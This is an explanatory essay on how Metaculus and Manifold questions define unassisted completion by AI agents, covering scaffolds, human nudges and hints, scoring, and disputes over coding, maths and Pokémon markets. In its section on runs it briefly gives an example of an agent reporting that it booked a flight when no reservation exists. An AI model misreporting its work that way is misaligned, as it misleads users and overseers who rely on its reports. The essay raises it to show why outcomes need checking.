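# How forecasting questions define unassisted completion by AI agents

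## How a forecasting question about an AI agent is written and settled

A forecasting question asks about a future event and comes with rules for deciding the answer, so that people can give probabilities or trade on it. Two websites, Metaculus and Manifold, host many such questions about artificial intelligence. Some concern broad milestones, such as the first "weakly general" AI system, which about 1,700 forecasters on Metaculus jointly expected around June 2028 when asked in June 2026. Others require an AI agent to accomplish a single feat, such as finishing a video game or proving a theorem, "autonomously" or "without human help" by some date. When the date arrives or somebody announces a success, a person, panel or organisation, called the resolver, rules on whether the agent did it. This official ruling is called the resolution, and the written rules it is based on are called the resolution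 criteria.

### Agents, runs and scaffolds

A language model on its own takes in text or images and produces text. To book a flight, it needs another program to give it the traveller's request and the search results, carry out the clicks it chooses, and report what happened so that it can choose the next step. This program is the scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. The model and the scaffold together make up an AI agent. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes a scaffold as a program that "handholds" a model through a long process with prompts, tools and advice.

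A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from the first instruction to the end. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes a run's transcript from its outcome. The transcript is the complete record of what the agent wrote and did, and the outcome is the state of the world afterwards. For example, an agent can report that it booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A resolver can use the outcome to check whether the task was completed, but needs the transcript, and probably some knowledge of the scaffold, to tell whether the agent did it alone.

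The scaffold matters because the same model can do much better in one scaffold than in another. Anthropic has reported that scaffold design substantially affects performance on long programming jobs, and one of its designs divided the work among a planner, a generator and an evaluator. So naming only the model in a forecasting question doesn't fully specify what is being tested.

An intervention is anything a person does during a run that changes what the agent does next. For example, the traveller intervenes by telling the agent that it has picked the wrong Friday. The original request does not count as an intervention because it starts the run. Writing the scaffold beforehand does not count either, although a programmer can build as much help into a scaffold as a traveller could give by typing during the run.

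### Metaculus: probabilities, scores and administrators

Any logged-in user can propose a question on Metaculus, and the staff write many themselves. According to Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, volunteer moderators review each proposal, usually within a week or two, and send back those that need work. They look for undefined terms, edge cases the author has not considered and sources that might disappear. They also use a separate checklist to confirm that the headline has the same scope as the criteria below it. Once a question opens, Metaculus strongly discourages changing its text, because people have already forecast on the old wording.

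Forecasters then enter a probability, which they can revise until the question closes. The site combines these into a Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. After the resolution each forecaster receives scores, and the simplest to follow is the Baseline score, which compares a forecast with a coin-flip guess of 50%. For a yes-or-no question it works out, at any given moment, as

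100 × (1 + log₂ *p*),

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the answer that turned out to be right. A forecast of 50% earns 0. A forecast of 80% earns +68 if the answer is YES and −132 if it is NO. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses these numbers to show why exaggeration does not pay. Somebody who really believes in an 80% chance can expect 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132, or about 28 points, by saying so, but only about 21 by saying 90%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The site averages the score over the question's whole life, and it also computes a Peer score, which measures each forecaster against the others on the same question.

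Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a public question on the platform, not the question's author or the volunteer moderators. Metaculus likens the resolution criteria to a legal contract, and administrators follow the written text wherever they reasonably can. The background section is informational and normally does not affect the resolution. For a small number of especially important questions, the criteria can name a Resolution Council, an individual or group with authority to decide the resolution.

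Since April 2023, Metaculus has had two labels for questions that cannot honestly be resolved as YES or NO. Administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous when they cannot establish what happened, and as Annulled when the facts are clear but the question did not provide for them. Neither counts towards anyone's score. Here, "annulment" means any cancellation of a question without a YES or NO answer. Metaculus argues that annulment is fairer because, when two people have carefully read the criteria and reached different but reasonable interpretations, a YES or NO ruling would give one of them a bad score through no fault of their own.

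In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at roughly 8%. They estimated a rate of about 4% for questions that their own AI system wrote, but they based this on three annulments in a sample of 100, and the margin of error runs from about 1% to just over 8%. Their questions dealt mostly with policy, markets, courts and diplomacy, so neither rate is a reliable guide to how often questions about AI agents are annulled.

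In the same study, an expert who resolved those 100 questions by hand, with some AI assistance, took an average of 13 minutes for each. Metaculus rejects proposals that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question seems important enough to justify the effort. Reading the transcript of an agent that worked for several days would take longer than that.

### Manifold: play money and the creator's judgment

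On Manifold, a question's creator is responsible for almost all of this. Anyone can create a market, as the site calls its questions, and it opens without review. The creator may trade in the market and later resolves it. James Grugett, one of Manifold's founders, recalls that nearly everyone who heard the plan early on thought it was crazy, and he credits the lack of review with much of the site's success.

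Traders on Manifold buy YES or NO shares with a play currency called mana, written M, and every new user receives M1,000. When the market resolves, each correct share pays M1 and each wrong one pays nothing, so the price of a YES share can serve as a probability. At a price of 75%, a trader can spend roughly M75 on 100 YES shares and collect M100 if the answer is YES, although a large purchase raises the price as it goes through. Unlike Metaculus forecasters, who report what they believe, Manifold traders only need to decide whether the current price is too high or too low and how much to stake.

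When the answer is unclear, the creator can also resolve the market to a probability, a percentage between NO and YES. At 30%, each YES share pays M0.30 and each NO share M0.70. Manifold recommends a full YES or NO unless the creator has a good reason to choose something in between. An annulment, which Manifold calls N/A, returns the traders' mana and takes back any profit they made by selling early. Only moderators or staff can order one. Some creators also publish standing rules. In *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns traders in his more subjective markets to "Know your judge", allows for settling at a reasonable probability when the answer stays uncertain, and treats N/A as a last resort.

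Manifold's guide for moderators lets them correct a creator's ruling when everyone agrees that it contradicts the criteria. If the ruling is defensible, "even if poorly", they may comment but should leave it alone. If the creator has gone missing and the criteria are unclear, three moderators must all agree on a reading; otherwise the market resolves to N/A. Under Manifold's *Guidance for running a market*, creators should also clarify vague criteria as problems come up and not exploit loopholes in their own markets. Clarifying criteria this way is sensible, but it can change a market's meaning after people have bet mana on it. Metaculus tries harder to avoid such changes and annuls more questions as a result.

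### Why "autonomously" settles little

Metaculus asks question writers to apply the Clairvoyance Test, which it credits to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future would be able to say definitively whether its criteria came true. One example that fails in the Metaculus guidelines is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" Even a clairvoyant who saw everything the system ever did could not tell whether a goal had been supplied by its creators. Anthropic holds its test tasks to a similar standard, under which two experts judging separately should reach the same verdict.

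The word "autonomously" has the same problem. Suppose a question reads: "Will an AI agent autonomously write a working program that turns photographs of receipts into a monthly expense report before January 1, 2028?" The criteria define nothing further. The task is modest, so the only difficulty is deciding how the question should resolve.

An engineer spends two weeks building a scaffold for this job. It converts each photograph to text before passing it to the model, supplies notes on common receipt layouts, and tests the program after every change. The first run hits its spending cap and stops. The second produces a program that gives wrong totals. The engineer adds a currency-conversion tool to the scaffold and starts a third run. During this run the agent asks whether the receipt dates put the day or the month first, and the engineer replies, "Day first." Four hours later the agent stops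 with half the program unwritten, and the engineer types, "Keep going." The finished program gives correct totals for the 200 receipts the engineer tries. The engineer posts the code online with a short account of how it was made, and someone asks for the question to resolve YES.

Before ruling, a careful resolver would want to know:

- what each of the two messages said, and whether the agent had asked for it;
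- whether the agent would have finished without them, which no transcript can prove and only further runs could test;
- who wrote the scaffold, how much of the work it did before the model saw a receipt, and how much of it would be useless for any other task;
- whether anybody altered the scaffold or the prompts after the third run began, as well as before it;
- how many runs there were in all, and whether the agent or the engineer recognised the third as the good one;
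- how long the successful run took and what it cost;
- whether any of the finished code came from the engineer;
- what counts as "working", and whether anyone else has tried the program on other receipts;
- whether a full transcript exists, and who besides the engineer has read it.

Hardly any of these questions can be answered from the outcome, a program that adds up receipts. Most of them concern one of six parts of unassisted completion, and good criteria would cover all six.

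| Part | What the criteria need to fix |
|---|---|
| Messages | What people may tell the agent during a run, from a content-free nudge such as "keep going", which carries no information about the task, to an answer or a correction. |
| Scaffold | What software may surround the model, how closely its makers may fit it to the task, and whether they may make a mid-run change, meaning an alteration to the scaffold or prompts after the run has begun. |
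| Demonstration | Whether somebody must produce an actual, documented run that meets the criteria, or whether good reason to believe that an agent could do the task is enough. |
| Limits | How much time, money and how many attempts the agent may use. |
| Credit | How much of the work people may contribute before the result belongs to them as well as to the agent. |
| Judge | Who makes the ruling, and what evidence that person or body must have. |

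Agents with very different reliability can each produce a single success. If this agent succeeds in one run out of three on average, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of three works is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. Engineers call this figure pass@3, or pass@*k* for *k* attempts. It assumes that a grader can pick out the correct attempt. The chance that all three work is (1/3)³, or under 4%, so "an agent can do this" is a fair description of pass@3 but a poor one of how often the agent succeeds in every run.

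A lenient resolver could call the receipts run autonomous, since the agent wrote the program and the engineer told it little that a customer would not have told a human programmer. A strict one could decline to, because of the date format alone or because of the two weeks of preparation. A Metaculus forecast of 80% would score +68 at any given moment under the lenient reading and −132 under the strict one, though the platform's own reasoning about fairness would favour annulling the question, which would leave it unscored. A Manifold trader who had paid M80 for 100 YES shares would gain M20 if the question resolved YES, lose the whole M80 if it resolved NO, and lose M30 if the creator settled it at 50%. Moderators would probably let any of those three rulings stand, since each is defensible.

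## Corrections, hints and nudges from people during the task

The engineer in the receipts example sent the agent two messages, "Day first" and "Keep going," during its successful run. Both were interventions, but they did not help the agent equally. To weigh a message, a resolver needs to know how much information it gave the agent and whether the agent could have finished without it.

### A scale of human messages

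The table starts with the initial instruction, which every run needs, and then orders the other messages by how much information they give the agent. The examples all use the same receipts program.

| Message | Example | Could the agent have finished without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial instruction | "Write a program that turns these photographs into a monthly expense report." | No, and nor could a human programmer. It becomes help only when it explains how to do the job. |
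| Content-free nudge | "Keep going." | Often, if the agent stopped for no good reason and would have carried on in another run. |
| Report that something is wrong | "The total for March is wrong." | Only if the agent would have found the fault by testing its own work. |
| Hint | "Look at how you handle refunds." | Perhaps, with more time. The person has narrowed the search. |
| Correction | "The program adds refunds. It should subtract them." | Doubtful, since the person has made the diagnosis. |
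| Taking over | The person rewrites the faulty function. | Nobody can tell from this run, because the agent did not finish that part. |

Reading the messages people send an agent is a better way to judge their help than counting them, since ten nudges can give an agent less information than one correction. Hints are especially easy to underrate because they can be very short. Google's Gemini model received a hint about an item called the Lift Key while playing Pokémon, and people still disagree about whether it matters.

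The reply "Day first" is hard to classify without looking at the receipts. If one of them is dated 25/03, the agent could have worked out the order itself, and the engineer only saved it that step. If every receipt is from the first twelve days of a month, the agent can't tell the order from the photographs, so the engineer has supplied a missing part of the initial instruction, which a human programmer would also have had to ask for.

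The best way to find out whether an agent needed a message is to rerun the agent several times from just before the person sent it, both with and without the message. Suppose the agent finishes in eight of ten runs with the message and three of ten without it. The message was not strictly necessary, but the agent would probably have failed without it. These extra runs cost money, though, and a resolver who doesn't have them has to guess whether the agent needed the message.

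### "Only a few comments": the Grugett coding market

In the summer of 2024, Manifold founder James Grugett asked an agent called MentatBot to make a change to Manifold's code. It produced a pull request, a set of proposed edits that a programmer reviews before merging. Grugett writes on his blog that the edits looked impressive at first, but almost every one was a little wrong. The agent wrote a helper function but never called it. It also introduced type errors, where a program treats one kind of data as another, and could not fix them.

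The next day Grugett opened a market, *Will AI agents be able to regularly code small features for us*, on whether agents would manage this kind of work within a year. Under its terms, he would write a paragraph or so describing a change, the agent would create a pull request, and he would leave "only a few comments" before merging it. The whole process had to take less than 30 minutes and work "fairly reliably".

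These terms deliberately allow interventions. On his blog, Grugett had proposed five levels of automation in software, and the market roughly matched the third, at which a person guides an AI towards whole features. He imagined that a feature requiring three hours of concentrated work could be finished in 15 minutes if a person wrote a paragraph of specification and a few comments. He gave this a 50% chance of arriving within a year and 75% within two. So the market was about whether a little supervision would be enough, and the answer depended on how much supervision counted as a little.

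When traders asked for more detail, Grugett put "fairly reliably" at 90%. He allowed "a little bit of back-and-forth" and general documentation about the codebase written for the agent, but thought it unfair to spell out how to make the changes for a particular feature. These answers did not limit what a review comment could say. A reviewer who wrote "call the helper function you created, and undo your edits to the library files" would have used up one comment and repaired much of MentatBot's failed attempt.

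By then Grugett was building a coding agent, first called Manicode and later Codebuff. One trader complained that an agent made by the judge, and presumably tuned to Manifold's code, changed the odds. Grugett promised to set a stricter standard if it proved unusually good at that codebase. On his blog he argued that such a product worked best when a person could direct it every 30 seconds, because models still got stuck on type errors or built on the wrong design. He told traders that Manicode did not yet qualify because he doubted it would work 90% of the time without manual intervention or long exchanges.

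#### The traders' trials

In the last months of the market, traders began posting pull requests as evidence. The most active was a Manifold developer with the username ian, who also held the most YES shares. The developer proposed testing agents on small features for the site, such as a button for tipping the author of a comment, and planned to film an attempt from scratch.

The trader CalibratedNeutral objected to ian, the largest YES holder, running the tests and asked that Grugett do them instead. ian thought this reasonable, but pointed out that Grugett had left Manifold and might not want to spend half an hour on them. They discussed asking another Manifold developer, or having Grugett try an agent on his new company's code. CalibratedNeutral accepted either, as long as Grugett judged whether the result met the criteria. The objection applies even if ian is honest, because whoever runs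 such a test chooses the feature, words the paragraph and decides when to step in, and can bias all three without meaning to.

The trials went ahead anyway, with mixed results:

- A colleague named Stephen gave an agent two prompts and had a pull request in what ian thought was under ten minutes. It contained a type error. ian said that one more prompt would fix it well within the limit, but more than 30 minutes after ian's first post CalibratedNeutral declared the attempt a failure. "oh we stopped paying attention", ian replied, unsure whether Stephen had ever told the agent about the error.
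- An agent from the coding company Cursor added a filter for the minimum size of bet to a list of trades. It had a good start in five minutes. The tester then asked it to replace numbered pages with continuous scrolling, and the whole job took less than 20 minutes.
- The same Cursor agent, from a single prompt, gave moderators a way to delete spam comments. Writing the prompt took a minute, the agent's work five, and testing another five to ten. The change touched nine files and about 200 lines.

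The type error is the most useful of these for judging human messages. Reporting it would have required no insight, since a standard program called a type checker finds such errors automatically, and an agent can run one. But the agent handed over its work with the error in place, and the fix depended on a person noticing it and typing a sentence. Nobody did, and the attempt failed when the 30 minutes ran out. On the scale above, the missing message would only have been a report that something was wrong.

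The request for continuous scrolling is different because the first version of the filter apparently worked, and the tester wanted the page to behave another way. A human programmer would have received the same comment, so it is only weak evidence against the agent.

#### One test and a YES

The market closed at the start of July 2025, after 334 traders had traded about M490,000. Grugett then ran one test himself. He chose Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because he considered it the best agent other than his own, and asked it to build a new agent template for Codebuff's multi-agent system. It succeeded, and he resolved the market YES on July 4. He did not say in his announcement how long the job took or how many comments he made. He added that agents consistently succeeded at small features "with an iteration or two of human feedback", though they often duplicated code and usually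 failed at larger tasks that needed real design.

A trader named Vitor Bosshard was surprised, because an agent template sounded to him more like a snippet of code than a change to how a deployed product works. That would put it at the second of Grugett's levels rather than the third. Bosshard wrote that if the AI was regularly coding such features, two or three better examples should be easy to give. Grugett replied that he was sympathetic and that the answer was not obviously YES. He pointed to the nine-file change for spam comments, and Bosshard conceded that the traders had posted several full features.

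Grugett also said that he had to choose between YES and NO, although Manifold lets creators settle at a probability. His ruling was defensible on human help, because the successful trials had needed only one or two short messages each. The evidence for 90% reliability was much weaker. An agent that worked only 60% of the time would still be more likely than not to pass a single test. A resolver who wanted the customary 95% confidence would need about 29 successes in a row, which an agent just short of 90% would achieve about 5% of the time. Grugett was relying on his extensive daily experience with these tools, which traders could not inspect.

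Another commenter on the market asked whether it counts "if I find myself rewriting most of the code that gets produced", and nobody answered. By the scale above it should not count, because someone who rewrites most of the code has taken over the task, however few comments they first left on the agent's work.

### How much help would a person have needed?

A similar Manifold market, *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?*, resolved the other way six months later. Its creator, vluzko, asked for an AI that could do the whole job of a new graduate programmer, including going "back and forth with managers about testing / requirements". An agent that exchanged no messages with people would therefore not have done the whole job. vluzko resolved the market NO on January 6, 2026, explaining that it still wasn't useful to give Claude Code a junior developer's amount of work and then only review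 the result.

A trader called AdamK disagreed and thought the written criteria had never mentioned that standard. Part of the argument was about an experiment by another user, Isaac King, who had spent more than $200 trying to get Claude to build a project. King said any junior developer worth hiring could have done it easily. AdamK asked what share of 2019 computer science graduates would have met the same specification in under 80 hours with "the same density of feedback" that King gave Claude, and guessed that 80% was a very generous upper limit.

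An agent that gets help can reasonably be compared to a junior programmer, though nobody had data on this. Junior programmers regularly get hints and corrections, and people still consider the software their work. If an agent needs about as much help as a competent person would, a question about replacing that person should probably allow it. A question about working alone should not, because a person who needed the same hints wouldn't be working alone either.

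### "Are you sure?": the Reeves maths market

In December 2025, Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday and uses the name dreev on Manifold, built a comparison of this kind into the rules of a Manifold market, *Does AI Pareto-dominate technical but non-mathematician humans at math?* The market compared AI with Reeves himself, who has a doctorate in algorithmic game theory and does maths for fun but does not consider himself a mathematician. Commenters had until January 10, 2026 to pose a problem that he could solve and that none of the leading models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) could. The market would resolve NO if anybody found one and YES otherwise, meaning that AI was at least his equal on every problem they tried.

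Reeves required an AI to get the answer in one go. Even an "are you sure?" that prompted it to correct itself would disqualify the success. He made an exception only if he was certain that he would have given the same wrong answer and needed the same nudge, in which case he could not claim to have beaten the AI on that problem.

He had in mind a real case, a puzzle in AGI Friday's *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall*, which he published as the market opened. A swimmer is in a circular lake, and a pursuer who is faster than her must stay on the shore. The problem is to find how fast she must swim to land before he reaches her. Let *s* be her speed divided by his. While her distance from the centre is less than *s* times the lake's radius, she can circle the centre in less time than he takes to run round the shore, so she can get exactly opposite him. If she then heads straight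 for land, she must cover (1 − *s*) of a radius while he covers π radii. She escapes if (1 − *s*)/*s* is less than π, which requires *s* to be above 1/(1 + π), or about 0.24.

A swimmer who leaves the inner circle at an angle can manage with about 0.22, which improves on the plausible first answer of 0.24. All three models initially gave 0.24, then found the better answer when told that it existed. Reeves thought he would have done the same. From "You can do better", the solver learns that something is wrong, which helps a good deal because most people would otherwise stop at 0.24. Under Reeves's exception, the message did not count against the AI because he thought he would have needed it too.

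The rules for Reeves were looser. He could take hints from people and even use AI, as long as he judged that his brain had contributed meaningfully and that he would have succeeded alone with about two full days of work. These rules favored the human side and later made the market very hard to resolve.

Isaac King asked what would happen if Reeves could solve a problem very reliably but the models got it right only 10% of the time. Reeves proposed that an AI should count as solving a problem if it gave the right answer in more than half of fresh sessions, which are new conversations with no memory of earlier attempts. Another commenter asked how reliable Reeves was in a fresh session, which nobody can measure because a person remembers the problem. Reeves also suggested settling the market at the best model's success rate on the hardest problem he could reliably solve.

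A fresh-session rule limits the effects of both human hints and luck. If a person sees a wrong answer and opens a new session, the agent gets no hint, and counting every session stops the person from reporting only the successful one. The rule remains useful for much stronger models because their answers can still vary between trials. In August 2026, AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face* predicted that AI would soon crush people in any mathematical contest with objective criteria for winning, but it also reported that the strongest GPT model then released could explain a joke about factorials in only some trials.

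### The digit-sum problem

Only one entry came close to a YES resolution. A user called TotalVerb described an operation on whole numbers in which you cut the string of digits into pieces wherever you like and add the pieces. For example, 124 can become 12 + 4 = 16, and then 1 + 6 = 7. The task was to prove that every number can reach a single digit in at most three such steps. *Partition and sum is fast* (2015) had already dealt with the same operation, so the models had to work without searching the web.

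Reeves began alone and thought he had a counterexample. He assumed that the best move is always to cut between every digit, which gives the smallest sum, and built an enormous number that takes four steps that way. TotalVerb told him it was not a counterexample and then, trying not to give the answer away, confirmed that always taking the smallest sum is not good enough. Reeves then realized that "you can pick partitions that yield lots of zeros."

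A smaller number, 1 followed by 22 nines, shows the trick. Cutting between every digit gives 199, then 19, then 10, then 1, which is four steps, one too many. Keeping the first two digits together as 19 gives 19 + 21 × 9 = 208, then 10, then 1, which is only three steps. Although 208 is larger than 199, its digits add up to 10 instead of 19.

The proof that Reeves posted turns this into a method. Let *S* be the sum of all the digits.

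1. If *S* is below 100, adding single digits works. The first step gives at most 99, the second at most 18 and the third at most 9.
2. If *S* is 100 or more, look at what happens when two neighbouring digits *a* and *b* stay together. They contribute 10*a* + *b* instead of *a* + *b*, so the total rises by 9*a*, which is never more than 81.
3. There are two ways to pair off neighbours along the whole number, starting from the first digit or from the second. Every digit except the last leads a pair in one of them. The better way therefore raises the total by at least 9(*S* − 9)/2, to at least 5.5*S* − 40.5.
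4. Between *S* and that upper total there is always a round number consisting of a 1 or a 2 followed only by zeros. Making the pairs one at a time moves the total up in steps of at most 81, so at some point it lands on the round number or no more than 80 above it.
5. The digits of such a total add up to at most 2 + 7 + 9 = 18. A second step brings it to 18 or less, and a third to a single digit.

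TotalVerb accepted the argument. Reeves later found and fixed flaws in his write-up, then told traders that he was agonising over the resolution. He wrote on Manifold that he had felt stuck and had reached the proof only through long discussion with GPT-5.2, which seemed to have supplied "all the actual good ideas". He thought GPT-5.2 deserved to be first author.

The public comments suggest that Reeves was a little hard on himself. TotalVerb considered two insights essential: that the first sum should have many zeros, and that pairing digits raises the total by multiples of 9. Reeves had announced the first in the thread, shortly after saying that he was using only his own brain. This was just after a hint from TotalVerb, but Reeves's rules allowed hints from people.

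The models did worse when they worked alone. Reeves found Claude "pretty hopeless". Gemini needed at least a prompt such as "but what if the digit string is chosen adversarially?", which is a hint because it directs attention to the worst cases. He thought GPT-5.2 might succeed with nothing more than "keep going". But TotalVerb read a proof that GPT-5.2 had produced by itself and found that it failed at the central step. The proof relied on a claim that implied a string of 102 ones could become a two-digit number in one step, but the smallest sum available is 102. The model had found the pairing of digits but missed the need for zeros. TotalVerb compared the result to a student running out of time in an exam.

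### Settling at 25% or 75%

Reeves was 50% confident that he had contributed meaningfully to the proof, and 50% confident that he could have found it alone in two days. He multiplied these to get 25% and suggested settling the market at that value.

A commenter noticed that this might be backwards. The rule named two conditions but didn't make clear whether a human victory required both or only one. If it required both, and the two doubts were independent, the chance of a human victory was 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Since a human victory meant NO, the market should then have settled at 75%. If one condition was enough, Reeves would fail only if both were false, so the chance of a human victory was 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%, and the market should have settled at the 25% he had suggested. 100 YES shares would pay M75 on the first reading and M25 on the second.

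The commenter preferred the first reading, which fits the text better. Someone who made a useful contribution but could never have solved the problem alone hasn't shown that a person can do what the AI can't.

The commenter also questioned whether the two doubts were independent. They probably weren't, since a person able to find the proof alone is more likely to have contributed to it. Suppose there was an 80% chance that Reeves had contributed if he could have solved the problem alone. Then the chance that both conditions held was 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, and the chance that at least one held was 60%. The market would settle at 60% or 40%, a much smaller difference than if the doubts were independent. These figures also assume that the AIs had failed, which Reeves still doubted. Any chance that GPT-5.2 could solve the problem in most fresh sessions would move all of them towards YES.

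The market was still unresolved on February 7, 2026. Its price was 28%, close to the figure Reeves had suggested. He had said that, to be fair, AI successes after January 10 should not count either, so in his view later models could not settle the question.

### When "keep going" carries information

Reeves was inclined to count a result as unassisted even if a person had told the AI to "keep going". He wrote that if such nudges were enough for GPT-5.2, the result should be either a success for the AI or a failure for himself, especially given how much help he had needed. However, his own rules rejected "are you sure?". Neither phrase contains any mathematics, which makes it appealing to allow "keep going" but doesn't distinguish it from the phrase his rules rejected.

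What matters is when the person sends the message. Suppose an agent's first answer to some problem is right 40% of the time. If somebody asks "are you sure?" after a wrong answer, the agent switches to the right one in a quarter of cases. If somebody asks after a right answer, it loses its nerve and abandons that answer, also in a quarter of cases. A person who knows the solution and asks only after wrong answers raises the success rate to

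0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55%.

A person who asks every time, whatever the answer, gets

0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 45%.

Both people type the same three words, but under a rule that requires success in more than half of sessions, the agent passes with the first person and fails with the second. The ten-point difference comes entirely from the first person's silence after right answers, which gives the agent no prompt to change them. The effect is more extreme on a multiple-choice question with four options, where an agent that knows nothing and never repeats an answer will be right after at most three nudges if the person nudges it only after wrong answers.

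A nudge gives the agent no information about its work only if the person would have sent it regardless of what the agent had just produced. That is easiest to guarantee when the sender cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Reeves was closer to this than TotalVerb would have been, since he needed TotalVerb to check the proof that GPT-5.2 wrote alone. The person can also choose the nudges before the run starts, for example by planning to send "check your work and continue" exactly three times and grade only the final answer. A program can send these messages just as well, and they are then part of the scaffold.

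"Keep going" in the receipts run looks fairly harmless by this test. The agent had stopped with half the program unwritten, which it could have discovered by looking at its own files. If the program had looked finished but the totals had been wrong, the engineer would have passed on more with the same two words, because the agent would have learned from the engineer's checking that there was a fault to find.

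## Software built around the model: the Pokémon disputes

A forecasting question that limits what people may tell an agent during a run must also account for the help they write into the scaffold beforehand. The best-documented arguments about this concern Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue, two nearly identical Game Boy games from the 1990s. The player explores towns, caves and mazes, catches creatures and trains them to fight, wins eight badges from gym leaders, and finally beats the Elite Four and a rival. In early 2025 Anthropic began reporting how far its Claude models got in Red, and a stream called Claude Plays Pokémon showed the attempts live. Manifold users soon opened markets on when a language model would finish the game.

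### Four kinds of help

A rule may need to treat these separately:

- General tools are useful for many tasks. They include a tool for pressing buttons, a notebook for the model, and a program that replaces old messages with a summary.
- Task-specific prompts tell the model how to approach one particular job. A developer can also give such a prompt to another copy of the model, which the main copy then consults as a helper.
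- Ordinary code does part of the task with no model involved. With a route-finding program, for example, the model names a destination and the program works out the steps.
- Mid-run changes can involve any of the other three.

Developers often call both a helper and a route-finding program "tools", but a helper can make any mistake the main model makes, while a correct route-finding program always finds the route.

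The receipts scaffold had the first three. Its automatic testing was a general tool, its notes on receipt layouts were a task-specific prompt, and its conversion of photographs to text was ordinary code. The engineer added the currency tool between runs, so it was not a mid-run change.

### The rules of Sketchy's market

A Manifold user called Sketchy created *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?* (2025) and offered bounties for improvements to the criteria. The criteria required a language model to finish any of the main Pokémon games with all the badges. They allowed unlimited attempts but no training specifically on Pokémon or other video games.

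Sketchy allowed custom prompts, knowledge files and unusual ways of presenting the game to the model. Changes made during a run could also be acceptable if they were general improvements, after which the model should be able to play from beginning to end without more changes. Help with a specific thing the model was stuck on would not be acceptable.

For ordinary code, Sketchy wanted "minimal" assistance and used Claude's automatic pathfinder as the point of comparison. Sketchy considered it "a little bit cheating" and added, "Something roughly twice as bad would maybe start to not count."

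The pathfinder lets Claude pick a point on the screen and then walks there. *Research Notes*, an anonymous experimenter's account of running three models on a simpler version of the Claude scaffold, reports that Claude 3.7 hardly ever used this tool. The experimenter thought it mostly sped things up for viewers, but also suspected that on the public stream it was hiding how badly Claude navigated. Traders therefore had to judge what would count as twice as much help as the pathfinder, when it was uncertain how much the pathfinder itself helped.

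### A helper added halfway through

On March 28, 2025, Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, began streaming Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as it played Pokémon Blue. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes this first run as a live development process in which Zhang changed the scaffold whenever difficulties arose. Gemini finished the game on May 2, after 813 hours.

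One of the changes came in Victory Road, a cave near the end of the game where the player has to push boulders onto switches. Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles there but was progressing slowly on the others. Zhang then added a helper, a second copy of Gemini with a prompt that explained how boulders move and how to write out a solution. The helper had no puzzle-solving program and had to work out each answer by reasoning.

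Julian Bradshaw, who followed these runs closely, told Sketchy the same day that this run should not count. Sketchy agreed that it was "significantly over the boundary of mid-game tweaks". The rules exclude the run because Zhang had added help for the specific problem Gemini was stuck on.

It is less clear whether Gemini needed the help. It had solved half the puzzles alone, and Zhang writes on his information page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), that it could occasionally succeed without the helper. Gemini had also written most of the helper's prompt. Much of Zhang's contribution was noticing that Gemini was struggling and deciding to give it a specialized helper for boulders. That is still an intervention, because Gemini had not made that decision itself.

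### The same helper from the start

Zhang then started a new run with the finished scaffold on May 17, but restarted it on May 22 so that viewers could watch it alongside a new Claude model. He promised not to change the prompts or tools, and to intervene only if Gemini became "hard-stuck due to a system limitation". In that case he would fix the problem and start over.

At one point Gemini walked onto a spot on a sloping road that a player can walk out of only by pressing buttons faster than the scaffold allowed. This was a system limitation rather than a hard puzzle, so an intervention would have been easy to defend. Gemini tried to get out for four hours, then escaped by using a move that flies the player to another town.

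The second run still had the boulder helper, which had counted against the first run but was acceptable this time. A trader called jack thought it broke the rule about minimal assistance, but Bradshaw pointed out that the rule covered only ordinary code and that the helper was "just an instance of Gemini with different prompting". Sketchy called it "the worst part to me" but accepted it because the rules allowed game-specific prompts and the helper was there from the start.

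Gemini finished the second run in 406.5 hours, half the time of the first. The scaffold was probably part of the reason, but Zhang had also switched to a newer version of the model. In the second run, two parts of Sketchy's rule on mid-run changes conflicted. The finished scaffold worked from beginning to end, which matched Sketchy's explanation of a general improvement. But the boulder helper also helped with a specific obstacle, which the rule excluded. Sketchy gave priority to the exclusion, though a clearer rule would have stated which part came first.

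### How much help was the map?

The map was harder to judge. Gemini was bad at reading the Game Boy screen, so Zhang's scaffold took information from the game's memory and gave it to the model as text. Ordinary code recorded each tile Gemini had seen, its terrain, how often Gemini had visited it, and where any door or staircase led. The code also worked out which tiles Gemini could currently reach, and it left unexplored areas blank.

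During one part of the game, Zhang stopped sending screenshots, and according to the *Gemini 2.5* report, Gemini did about as well without them. During that part, then, Gemini was playing almost entirely from text the scaffold had prepared. By April 2025, Gemini had got further in about 68,000 actions than Claude had in about 215,000. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon?* warned against a direct comparison because Gemini's scaffold supplied more detailed labels and a map.

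jack argued that Claude's pathfinder worked only on the current screen, while Gemini's map covered everything it had explored. Bradshaw thought the map was an allowed knowledge file because it filled in only as Gemini explored. He also noted that Claude's scaffold took similar information from the game's memory. jack replied that Claude's version was simpler and less reliable, since it marked doors as unreachable. Sketchy could see both sides but ruled on June 4 that the run would count if it finished with no extra help, while describing it as "on the edge".

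After Gemini finished, Bradshaw passed on an objection from a viewer, MrCheeze, who thought the map was "more like 100x as much help as Claude's navigator". MrCheeze was thinking mainly of the Safari Zone, where the player pays to enter and has only 500 steps to search four connected areas for things needed later in the game. Wandering almost at random would never work there, and MrCheeze thought no model was close to moving efficiently enough without a map. Even with the map, Gemini needed 17 visits in the first run and five in the second.

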